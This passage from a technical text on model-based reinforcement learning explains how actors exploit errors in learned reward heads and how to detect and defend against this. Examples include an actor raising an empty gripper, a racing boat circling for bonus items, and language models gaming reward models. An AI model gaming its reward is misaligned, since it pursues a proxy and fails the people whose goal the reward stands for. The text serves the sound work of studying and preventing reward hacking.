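For a neural network, the main difficulty is finding $\delta$. Because $\delta$ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those missing from the data, a low average error on test episodes does not bound it. One state-action pair with a completely wrong prediction makes $\delta$ equal to 1 and reduces the safe horizon to 2 for a tolerance of 1. Total variation is also too strict a measure for continuous states, and the theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions. An agent with latent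 states also has errors in its encoder and reward head. In practice, the theorem is useful for showing how quickly accuracy requirements rise with the horizon, but the rollout length has to come from measurements on the agent.

### Choosing a defence

The error curves and the split of the return gap show which symptom is present. After the change, the actor's real return should rise in repeated training runs. The check in the last column helps show whether the defence worked for the expected reason.

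| Defence | Suitable symptom | Cost | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short branched rollouts | Low one-step error, but rollout error that rises ever faster | The predicted return depends more on the critic | Compare the critic's value at the last state with the real return that follows |
| Adaptive stopping | Rollouts that stay accurate in some regions and drift in others | Several networks to train; the critic may overfit | Compare stopping points with errors in real replays, and watch the critic's loss |
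| Chunked predictions | Unstable gradients through repeated model calls, or errors that grow over a few steps | The actor cannot react within an imagined chunk | Compare errors at each step with those of a one-step model, and try a shorter and a longer chunk |
| Training on the model's own predictions | Drifted states that look different from real ones, in a nearly deterministic environment | Extra rollouts during training; one-step error may rise | Plot one-step and rollout errors together |
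| Starts near failures | Decisive moments that come late in long episodes | Recordings from just before the failures | Measure real success from ordinary starting states |
| A fixed real first frame | Imagined scenes whose layout or objects change over time | Probably less useful with a moving camera | Compare long imagined and real videos, then retrain the actor without the frame |
| New runs from the current actor | Low error for recorded actions, high error for the actor's own | More time in the real environment | Compare with the same number of runs from the old actor |

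## Detecting an actor that exploits the reward head

When splitting the return gap into its sources suggests that the reward head is at fault, one has to compare predicted and true reward on the states that training leads the actor to. These states may be rare in the head's test data.

### How training leads the actor to the head's errors

The reward head's weights stay fixed while the actor trains, so predicted reward can rise only if the head's inputs change. Let $\theta$ be the actor's weights. Their effect on the predicted reward at step $k$ has two parts:

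$$\frac{d\hat r(\hat s_k,a_k)}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial\hat r}{\partial s}\,\frac{d\hat s_k}{d\theta}}_{\text{through the latent state}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial\hat r}{\partial a}\,\frac{da_k}{d\theta}}_{\text{through the action}}$$

The effect on the latent state builds up along the rollout, because every earlier action passes through the transition model $\hat f$:

$$\frac{d\hat s_{k+1}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial\hat f}{\partial s}\,\frac{d\hat s_k}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial\hat f}{\partial a}\,\frac{da_k}{d\theta}$$

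Dreamer's reward head takes only the latent state as input, so the actor needs at least one imagined transition to influence the predicted reward. If the head also takes the action, as TD-MPC2's does, the actor can gain in a one-step rollout from a real, correctly encoded state by choosing an action whose reward the head overestimates.

The slope $\partial\hat r/\partial s$ gives the direction in which the predicted reward rises, whether or not the true reward does. Image classifiers have the same weakness. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) adjusted a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99.

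Removing the gradient does not remove the problem, because an actor trained with the Reinforce estimator finds the same errors by trial. Suppose it draws a single action $a$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a smooth reward head,

$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,\mathbb E[\hat r(a)]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\Big[\hat r(a)\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\Big]}_{\text{trial and error}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\hat r'(a)\big]}_{\text{differentiating the head}}$$

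Both methods therefore push the actor in the same direction on average, including towards the head's errors, but they differ in noise. If $\hat r(a)=0.8a$, $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, the derivative is 0.8 for every sample, while the trial-and-error estimates average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 1.13. Averaging 1,000 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.04.

Tian and colleagues found a related failure in the cross-entropy method, a gradient-free planner that repeatedly samples action sequences and concentrates on those with the lowest predicted cost. On Wall, a task in which the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the predicted cost kept falling, but the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and dropped to 0.39 after 30. The cost was the distance to the goal in latent space, not the output of a trained reward head, so the experiment is evidence about this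 kind of search and not about reward heads.

### A feature that accompanies reward

Consider a robot arm that has to lift a cup, in an environment whose reward equals the cup's height. Heights are scaled so that the cup's height has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the data. The latent state contains two features:

- The cup feature $z_c$ is the cup's height plus noise with a variance of 0.25, because the cup is small in the image.
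- The gripper feature $z_g$ is the gripper's height. It differs from the cup's height by independent noise with a variance of only 0.05, because the gripper was nearly always holding the cup.

A linear reward head predicts $\hat r=w_cz_c+w_gz_g$. Least squares weights each feature in proportion to the inverse of its noise variance:

$$w_c=\frac{1/0.25}{1+1/0.25+1/0.05}=0.16,\qquad w_g=\frac{1/0.05}{1+1/0.25+1/0.05}=0.80$$

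The head's mean squared error is 0.04, so it accounts for 96% of the variance in reward, including on new recordings of the same kind. A head that used only the cup feature would have an error of 0.20, so training favours the feature that does not cause reward.

Now suppose that in one imagined rollout the arm has time either to grasp the cup and lift it by 2, or to leave it and raise the empty gripper by 3:

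| Plan | Cup feature | Gripper feature | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grasp and lift the cup | 2 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |
| Raise the empty gripper | 0 | 3 | 2.40 | 0 |

The actor learns to raise the empty gripper. The transition model makes no mistake in either plan.

A few counterexamples in the data may not correct this. If one recorded state in 200 shows the empty gripper at a height of 3, the weights become 0.26 and 0.68. The head then predicts about 2.0 for the empty gripper and 1.9 for the lifted cup, so the order is still wrong, although the head accounts for more than 93% of the variance. With one such state in 100, the head predicts a slightly higher reward for the lifted cup.

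The example depends on the noise in the cup feature, because without it the best weights would be 1 for the cup and 0 for the gripper. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) describes a similar two-feature case, in which a clean feature that merely accompanies reward is favoured over a noisier feature of the true cause. Random behaviour rarely reaches the state that would expose the mistake.

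Reward models for language models can fail in the same way. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that a latent representation can encode features that correlate with reward in the training data as if they caused it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives answer length and style as examples.

### Separating errors in the head from errors in the task

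A high predicted reward for bad behaviour can have three causes. The reward head may be wrong about real states that the data cover well. It may be wrong about latent states that no observation would produce. Or it may correctly predict an environment reward that does not match what the designer wanted.

Let $\hat r$ be the predicted reward, $r$ the environment's reward and $u$ the value of the outcome to the designer. The total excess is then

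$$\hat r-u=\underbrace{(\hat r-r)}_{\text{error in the head}}+\underbrace{(r-u)}_{\text{error in the task}}$$

Replacing $\hat r$ with $r$ removes the error in the head and leaves the error in the task. In the cup example, suppose the designer wanted the cup on a shelf:

| Situation | Predicted reward | Environment's reward | Value to the designer | Excess after substitution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
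| The empty gripper rises, as in some recordings | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The imagined latent state matches no possible image | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The arm holds the cup in the air and never puts it down | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When a latent state is impossible, the true reward has to be measured by replaying the rollout's actions in the real environment. The replay also replaces the transition model's prediction, so the substitution tests are still needed to show whether better transitions alone would have been enough. If the reward head still predicts too high a reward for the encoded real state, the head is wrong about a real state. Otherwise the excess came from the imagined state, which may be impossible or may be possible but wrong.

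A badly specified task produces no return gap, because the actor earns the reward that the model predicted. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. Comparing predicted and environment reward would not have revealed the problem. Detecting it requires someone to watch the behaviour or record a separate measure of success, such as whether the cup is on the shelf.

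### The definition of a hackable reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's expected returns under two reward functions in the same environment. The two functions are hackable with respect to a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

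$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

The two plans for the cup meet this condition because lifting the cup has a higher true reward, but raising the empty gripper has a higher learned reward.

A wrong reward is not always hackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1. A reward that omits the third room is wrong but never reverses the order of two plans. A reward that counts only the first room can reverse the order, because it ranks cleaning that room alone above cleaning the other two.

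If the robot may use any stochastic policy, almost every imperfect reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is the sum of each state-action pair's reward times its discounted number of visits, so it is linear in those visits. Outside these two cases, some small change in the visits raises one return and lowers the other.

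For a finite set of policies, an imperfect but unhackable reward exists, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this condition, which the original theorem omitted.

The definition is therefore a poor test for a trained reward head. Nearly every head is hackable by this definition, yet the harm in practice may still be small, as with exploitable transition models. The practical task is to check whether the current actor has reached an error that matters.

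A wrong ranking of two policies also does not show whether the transition model or the reward head is at fault. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if a wrong transition model reverses the order of two policies, some wrong reward function reverses it too under the true transitions. Let $F$ and $F'$ be the real visit counts of the better and the worse policy. Using $F'-F$ as the reward makes the worse policy's return higher by $\|F'-F\|^2$. A test of the reward head therefore has to compare predicted and true reward on the same states.

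### Following predicted and true reward during training

The basic test produces two curves:

1. Save the actor at regular intervals during training.
2. Run each saved actor in the real environment and encode its observations.
3. At every step, record the head's prediction and the environment's reward for the same state and action.
4. Plot the average of each against training time.

If predicted reward rises while true reward stays flat or falls, the actor is reaching real states whose reward the head overestimates. If the head keeps training, one frozen copy should also score all the saved actors, because otherwise a change in the curve could come from the head rather than the actor.

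The predicted and true rewards need to be compared at short intervals during training. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which both rewards rose at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the predicted reward kept rising. A comparison made only at the end would not show when training should have stopped.

An actor can exploit the reward head without a rise in predicted reward. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) studied a video generator trained with learned rewards. The rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range, and the videos hardly improved. Some high-scoring videos had hidden objects or impossible physics, and one with an obstructed view scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. Watching the highest-scoring episodes is therefore useful even when the reward curves look harmless.

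The head's accuracy should also be measured on states the current actor visits. In the cup example, the mean squared error on ordinary recordings is 0.04, while the squared error for the raised empty gripper is $2.4^2=5.76$, or 144 times as large. A random sample of old recordings would contain almost no states like this one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift in language models, where strong optimisation leads to outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. The test episodes must be new, because the head may already have trained on older episodes from the same actor.

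For tasks with a success signal, the head's false-positive rate on the actor's own failures is more useful than its overall accuracy, which can be misleading. Suppose a head recognises every success but also labels 26% of failures as successes. If the actor succeeds in 5% of episodes, only about 17% of the episodes that the head rewards are real successes.

### A reward model that accepted an unfinished task

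Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, give an example of an actor exploiting such false positives. In Assemble-Nut, a simulated robot arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward came from a vision-language model, which received the camera images and a text description of the task and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

The actor trained only on these judgements. Over five training runs, its predicted reward rose, but it never completed the task. The vision-language model often reported success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut.

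The actor trained in the simulator itself, so errors in a learned transition model cannot explain the result. It also received no gradients from the simulator or the vision-language model, which supports the view that trial and error is enough to exploit a reward. But the reward model took images as input, not latent features, and had not been trained on the task's own rewards. A small head trained on an agent's latent states might make different errors, and the experiment does not show how often it would make them.

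Gumbsch and colleagues also ran what amounts to a reward substitution. With the simulator's true reward, agents reached peak success rates of about 60% to 80% on four tasks, including Assemble-Nut. With most of the learned reward models in the comparison, agents had little or no success.

They then reduced the false positives without retraining the vision-language model. A second model repeatedly rewrote the task description and tested each version on clips from three demonstrations. For PickPlace-Can, a task in which the robot moves a can, the results on those clips were:

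| Task description | Successes recognised | Failures labelled as successes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 100% | 26.1% |
| Rewritten | 68.8% | 0% |

Agents trained with the rewritten descriptions had higher success rates, even though the reward model now missed almost a third of the successes in the clips. This suggests that false positives hurt training more than missed successes did. But the clips all came from successful demonstrations, so the 0% false positive rate applies only to moments before a task was complete, not to the new mistakes an actor might make.

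### Searching for overrated states

An actor reveals only the errors it happens to reach during training, but a separate search can find others first. The simplest search starts from an encoded real state and moves the latent vector in the direction that raises the predicted reward. With the linear head above, a move of length $d$ raises the prediction by up to $0.82d$, so the prediction can grow without limit as $d$ increases. An unconstrained search will therefore always find very high predictions, most of them for states that no action could produce.

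A more informative test searches over action sequences from real starting states, using the transition model to generate the latent states. The sequences with the highest predicted reward are then run in the real environment, along with some random sequences for comparison. For each sequence, the gap between predicted and actual reward can be split between the transition model and the reward head as before.

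Some overestimation is normal, since choosing the highest predictions also selects for favourable noise. A second reward head with different initial weights helps identify this noise. If it does not overrate the same states, the original error was probably noise in one network. If both heads overrate the raised empty gripper, the cause is probably in the data or the latent features.

Unusual latent states are not a reliable warning sign. Tian and colleagues tested whether scores calculated from the model's predictions could distinguish failing plans from successful ones. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training state had an AUROC of 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, which is about chance. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans ended in a predicted state as close to the training data as a real image would be, but the actual outcome was different.

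Tian and colleagues ran the planner's current plan in the simulator after every search iteration. They counted the problems that an earlier plan solved but the final plan failed. The share of such problems was between 14% and 68% in seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner. The same count works for saved versions of an actor. If early versions solved tasks that the final one fails, while predicted reward kept rising, training may have gone on too long.

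### Ranking actions from the same start

A reward head can be accurate on average and still fail to distinguish good actions from bad ones. One test is to run a successful and a failing action sequence from the same starting state and check whether the successful one gets the higher predicted reward. Because the starting state is identical, the reward head cannot rank the sequences correctly based on an easy scene or a familiar background alone.

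Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, carried out a large test of this kind on released robot models. Some of these models predict a value for an action sequence, and others generate a video of its outcome. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations and changed the actions from a certain moment on, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. They ran every altered sequence to find out whether it really failed. For $N$ pairs of successful actions $a_i^+$ and failing actions $a_i^-$ from starts $x_i$, the average difference in predicted value is

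$$\Delta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[V(x_i,a_i^+)-V(x_i,a_i^-)\big]$$

The main test used 484 failures and 1,196 successes from LIBERO-Goal, one of the LIBERO task groups. The baseline model had further training on the official data. The repaired model, CureWM, also trained on other altered sequences from LIBERO-Goal, both failed and successful. LIBERO-10, a group of tasks for which CureWM had no altered sequences, served as a test of transfer:

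| Tasks | Model | Failures rated above 0.5 | Difference $\Delta$ | AUROC | Successes rated 0.5 or below |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LIBERO-Goal | Baseline | 79.6% | 0.003 | 0.495 | 31.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | CureWM | 30.2% | 0.282 | 0.743 | 38.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | Baseline | 2.5% | −0.001 | 0.483 | 99.1% |
| LIBERO-10 | CureWM | 2.5% | 0.003 | 0.493 | 99.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the baseline gave successes and failures almost the same value. CureWM separated them much better, but rejected slightly more successes. The table shows the best of four training runs. Across those runs, the share of failures rated above 0.5 ranged from 30.2% to 43.0%.

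Measuring only how often a model overrates failures is not enough, because a reward head that predicts zero everywhere would pass such a test. On LIBERO-10, both models had a rate of just 2.5%, but only because they gave nearly everything a low value.

The type of failure in the training data also mattered. Xu and colleagues compared 140 new failures from a robot policy with 140 altered demonstrations, using the same successful examples and number of training steps. The difference $\Delta$ was 0.014 with the policy failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations. Training on the policy failures had mostly lowered the values of good and bad actions together. The two sets also differed in the kind and timing of their failures, so the shared start may not be the only reason for the result.

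Demonstrations alone can be insufficient. If the data contain only one action $\pi(x)$ for each situation $x$, then a predictor $f(x,a)$ has the same training loss as $h(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$, which ignores the action. A network may still learn to use the action, but the data give it no direct reason to.

In a test on a physical robot, Xu and colleagues compared the generated outcome of each failing sequence with recorded successes and failures. The number of generated outcomes that looked more like successes fell from 27 of 30 with the baseline to 10 of 30 with CureWM. This measure tends to overstate success. In the first half of the test, it classified 6 of CureWM's 15 predictions as successful, while a majority of human raters classified none as successful.

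Better ranking did not lead to better control. Average success on the LIBERO tasks was 96.8% for the baseline and 96.6% for CureWM. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, training on altered grasps produced the largest difference in predicted value, but success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. The study tested value predictions and generated videos but did not train an actor against them. A good ranking is a useful check on a reward signal, but an actor trained on that signal could still find other errors.

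The choice of test cases also matters. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven robot world models could reproduce how success rates changed after small changes to a scene. On one set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change. The study tested generated rollouts, not reward heads, but its results suggest choosing starting states where a small change turns success into failure. Obvious failures, such as an arm that never moves, would make the test too easy.

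### Evidence on reward heads that read latent states

Few experiments have directly tested how actors exploit latent reward heads, and much of the work on learned models does not address the question. *RENEW* (2026), for example, notes that such models may also predict rewards but deals only with their transitions.

Some agents train on a reward computed from latent states. *DiWA* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve a robot policy in imagined rollouts, with a classifier providing the reward. A penalty keeps the policy close to its original version so that it does not overfit to the model's errors.

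*Dream to Remember* (2026) uses the same type of classifier and gives a reward for every imagined step that the classifier labels as solved. Without a stopping rule, the actor could collect reward repeatedly from a single misjudged state, so rollouts end once the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.90. This limits the reward from one error, but a confident false positive still counts as a success.

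The classifier's positive examples are demonstration states after the task is complete, and its negative examples are the other states in the same demonstrations. An actor can reach states unlike either, such as a grasp that slips or an object placed just outside the target. Failed attempts from the same starting states would test the classifier on these cases before an actor trains against it. *Dream to Remember* did not train a latent reward for A2World, another learned model, because A2World was not accurate enough for optimising a policy inside it.

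## Protecting the reward head from the actor

Defences against compounding error do not fix a reward head that is wrong about real states. In the cup example, the transition model is already correct, but the actor still raises the empty gripper because the reward head predicts a reward of 2.40.

Shorter rollouts do not help either once the critic has learned from the same false rewards. Suppose the actor keeps the empty gripper raised forever. With $\gamma=0.997$, a critic trained on the predicted rewards approaches $2.4/0.003=800$, and the predicted return of a rollout of $H$ steps is

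$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\cdot2.4+\gamma^H\cdot800=800$$

for every $H$. The true return is zero. Shortening the rollout only moves the false return from the reward head's terms to the critic's.

### Fresh labels for the states the actor reaches

The most direct repair is to run the current actor in the real environment, record the true rewards, retrain the head on the larger dataset and then train the actor again. Agents that keep collecting data do this anyway. In the cup example, the predictions change as follows when states with an empty gripper at height 3 make up a growing share of the data:

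| Share of such states | Weight on cup feature | Weight on gripper feature | Prediction for empty gripper | Prediction for lifted cup |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 1.92 |
| 1% | 0.33 | 0.59 | 1.76 | 1.83 |
| 5% | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 1.71 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 1.63 |

The share of new labels in the dataset matters more than their number. A thousand new states in a dataset of a million make up only 0.1%, which is too little to correct the reward head's ordering, so it can help to sample them more often during training.

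One round of labels may not be enough. At a share of 5%, the gripper feature still has a weight of 0.28. If the arm has time to raise the empty gripper to a height of 7, the head predicts a reward of 1.93, more than it predicts for the lifted cup, and the actor goes back to raising the empty gripper, now higher than before. Another round of labels would then cover the new height.

Training the reward head on more labels cannot restore information that the encoder has dropped. If the latent state contains only the gripper's height, the head must give the same reward to a full and an empty gripper at that height. In that case, the encoder needs to be fixed.

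The labels also have to be right. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking in large models that when the labels come from another learned model, this evaluator and the policy can adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots. For example, a camera-based success detector that misses a slipped cup will miss it in every round.

After relabelling, one can check the reward head by comparing predicted and true reward on new episodes from the retrained actor, before those episodes enter the training data. States from earlier exploits are also worth keeping as a fixed test set, because a later round of training can bring back an old error.

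### Training the head on imagined states

A reward head can be correct on every real state and still mislead the actor, because the transition model may produce states that never occur in the real environment. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates this with a simple video game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for a hit, or 20 if the hit is in the centre of a target. The shape of the explosion shows how many points the hit earned.

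In one experiment, the transition model predicted each pixel from a patch of the previous image that was too small to show both the target and the bullet below it. After a hit, it produced a malformed explosion. A hand-written reward rule that was correct on every real image gave no points, because the malformed explosion did not contain the shapes that the rule required. Inside the model, shooting therefore brought a penalty and no reward. More real images would not have helped, since none would have contained the malformed explosion.

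Talvitie's solution pairs each imagined state $z_t$ with the real state $s_t$ that the same actions produce, as in self-correcting training. The head then trains on the example

$$(z_t,a_t)\mapsto r(s_t,a_t)$$

so it learns to give the malformed explosion the 20 points that the real hit earned. For rollouts of $T$ steps, Talvitie proved that the average error in the predicted return is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb E\,\big|r(s_t,a_t)-\hat r(z_t,a_t)\big|$$

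The return is a sum of rewards, so the error in a predicted return cannot exceed the sum of the reward errors at each step. This bound has no separate term for wrong states, so an imagined state can look nothing like the real one without adding to the bound, provided that its predicted reward is right. The usual bound counts every wrong state as an error of up to the maximum reward, and Talvitie showed that the bound based on reward errors is tighter.

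The experiments compared three reward functions: the hand-written rule, a head trained on real images, and a head trained on imagined images paired with the real rewards. With the small patch, even the self-correcting transition model from Talvitie's earlier work failed when combined with the hand-written rule and did poorly with the head trained on real images. With the head trained on imagined images, the planner did about as well as one with a perfect model. In another version of the game, where the centres of the targets moved in a way the model could not predict, a planner with an ordinary one-step model did better than random play when its reward head was trained on imagined images.

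This result also affects how to interpret the substitution tests. An agent that fails with the true reward rule and learned transitions may still succeed with a reward head fitted to those transitions.

The guarantee assumes a deterministic environment and actions that do not depend on the imagined state, and both assumptions matter for an ordinary actor. Suppose a ball rolls left or right with equal probability, and only left earns a reward of 1. In a perfect model, the imagined ball also rolls left half the time, but independently of the real one. Imagined states on both sides then have an average reward label of 0.5, so the head cannot learn which side earns the reward.

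Labels can also conflict when a wrong imagined state looks like a correct one. If the model predicts a firm grasp but the real cup slips, the head is trained with a label of 0 on a state that looks like a success, so it predicts less reward for good grasps. The head also adapts to the mistakes of one transition model, so it needs retraining whenever that model changes.

Recorded episodes can supply pairs of imagined and real states without a simulator, but only for the recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues use a simpler method in Dreamer 4, training the reward head on recorded latent states with added noise, though this noise may not resemble the model's actual errors. With either method, the head's error needs to be measured on new pairs and separately on real states alone, because training can make the head more accurate on imagined states but less accurate on real ones.

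### Several reward heads

Another defence trains several reward heads and distrusts rewards on which they disagree. The agent can use the lowest prediction, or it can subtract some multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. Suppose three heads make these predictions:

| State | Three predictions | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation | True reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lifted cup | 1.9, 2.0, 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.82 | 2 |
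| Odd latent state | 5.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Raised empty gripper | 2.4, 2.5, 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.32 | 0 |

Only the first head overrates the odd latent state. The mean still ranks that state above the lifted cup, while both cautious rules reject it. Neither rule helps with the empty gripper, because all three heads learned to reward the gripper's height. Their predictions agree, so the penalty for disagreement subtracts nothing, and the lowest prediction is still higher than any prediction for the lifted cup.

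Taking the minimum of the heads' predictions becomes more cautious as heads are added. If the heads' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the minimum is on average $0.85\sigma$ below the true value with three heads and $1.54\sigma$ below it with ten. One head that wrongly predicts a low reward can also cause the actor to reject a good action. Subtracting the heads' disagreement instead requires someone to choose a weight, which sets how cautious the rule is.

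Partial agreement already limits the benefit. If the errors of any two heads have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the mean of $K$ heads is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big)$$

With $\rho=0.5$ and ten heads, the standard deviation falls only from $\sigma$ to $0.74\sigma$. The expected overestimate for the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good plans falls from about $3.2\sigma$ to $2.4\sigma$, and even an unlimited number of heads would leave about $2.3\sigma$.

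The experimental evidence comes from language models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could give very different rewards once a language model was trained against them. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when their members differed in the random seed for pretraining than when they differed only in the seed for the final training stage. Some exploits survived with both kinds of ensemble because all members made similar errors. Reward heads that share one encoder are probably closer to the weaker kind, so separate encoders are worth trying. Separate encoders would still all learn the gripper feature if the gripper held the cup in every recording.

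*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same failure when several language models judged another model's answers to school mathematics problems. The reward curve was smoother than with a single judge. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

Disagreement may not be a good guide to which states need labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which choosing examples by ensemble uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. The uncertainty was only weakly related to the error, which Gleave and Irving attributed partly to the ensemble members sharing the same underlying language model. It is therefore useful to measure the true reward of states to which every head assigns a high reward, since the defence already handles states with high disagreement.

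### Keeping the actor close to recorded behaviour

The agent can also leave the head's errors in place and make it harder for the actor to reach them. Dreamer 4 does this with its behavioural prior, the frozen imitating copy of the actor described earlier. During imagination training, the program minimises

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{i\in D^-}\ln\pi(a_i|s_i)-\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{i\in D^+}\ln\pi(a_i|s_i)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot|s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(\cdot|s_i)\big]$$

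The set $D^+$ contains the imagined states where the predicted return was at least as high as the critic's estimate, and $D^-$ contains the rest. The first term makes the actions taken in $D^-$ less likely, and the second makes those in $D^+$ more likely. The third term measures how far the actor's action probabilities have moved from the prior's, using the KL divergence averaged over all $N$ states. Hafner and colleagues set $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.3$.

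The first two terms use only the sign of the difference between the return and the estimate, so a return that is 100 too high pushes the actor no harder in that update than one that is 0.1 too high. The larger error still distorts the critic's targets.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Dreamer 4's version penalizes the actor more for favoring actions that people rarely took than the reverse direction would. If the recorded players chose one of two actions once in 1,000 times and the actor chooses it half the time, the divergence is 2.76, which adds 0.83 to the loss. With the two policies swapped, the divergence would be only 0.69.

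The actor and the reward head both take their inputs from the same large network, so training the actor could change the features that the reward head depends on. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues also freeze that network and update only the actor and the critic. Training the whole network brought small gains, but they then had to keep training on the original prediction and reward losses too.

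The prior is the imitating actor before imagination training, so comparing it with the finished agent shows how much the penalty lets the actor improve. Imagination training raised the share of episodes that produced an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%, measured over 1,000 episodes, and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The share that produced a diamond rose from zero to 0.7%, or seven episodes. Success with the easiest item, a log, was 99.6% before and 99.1% after.

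These numbers show that the agent could improve under the penalty, but not that the penalty prevented reward hacking. The published ablations mostly cover the video model and alternative ways of imitating the players, and they do not include a run without the prior. A prior also gives no protection against false rewards for things the recorded players did. One can test the prior's effect by training actors with several values of $\beta$ and plotting their true returns next to their predicted ones.

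### Limiting the states visited

Small changes in action probabilities can greatly change which states the robot reaches. Suppose one action at each step drops the robot into a pit it cannot leave. The prior takes this action with probability 0.001 and the actor with probability 0.01. The KL divergence is only 0.014 per step, but over 100 steps the chance of ending in the pit rises from 10% to 63%. If the reward head predicts too high a reward in the pit, a penalty on action probabilities does little to keep the actor out.

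*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead proposes limiting the states and actions the policy visits. It starts from a base policy under which the learned and true rewards have correlation $r$. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on the learned reward earns less true reward than the base policy.

Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that a policy spends on a state-action pair. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence

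$$\chi^2=\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}\Big[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\Big]$$

A policy that spends all its time on half of the base policy's visits, and so makes each of them twice as often, has $\chi^2=1$. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the gain over the base policy in learned reward per step and $\Delta$ the gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

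$$\Delta\ge\frac1r\Big(\hat\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

With $r=0.8$, $\hat\Delta=1$ and $\chi^2=1$, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the same predicted gain requires $\chi^2=4$, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the base policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a tighter bound by considering the worst true reward compatible with the correlation:

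$$\Delta\ge r\hat\Delta-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\hat\Delta^2}$$

Moving towards pairs with high learned reward uses up part of the divergence, and only the rest can lower the true reward in ways the learned reward does not show. In the first example, nothing is left, and the guaranteed gain is 0.8. In the second, the bound is still negative, at −0.24. Training on this objective gave better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments.

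Both guarantees require that the actor visit only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits. The correlation does not constrain the true reward on other pairs, so it could be arbitrarily low there.

To apply the penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a discriminator, a network that learns to tell which of the two policies a visit came from. Its output is used to estimate the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}}$, and a multiple of this ratio is subtracted from the reward at each step. They tested the method on tasks whose rewards can be exploited. In the traffic task, self-driving cars were rewarded for a high average speed, but the true aim was short journeys. Without the penalty, the cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely.

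The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and all three limits use the chi-squared divergence:

| Task | Base policy | No limit | Limit on action probabilities | Limit on states | Limit on state-action pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −2.18 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 |
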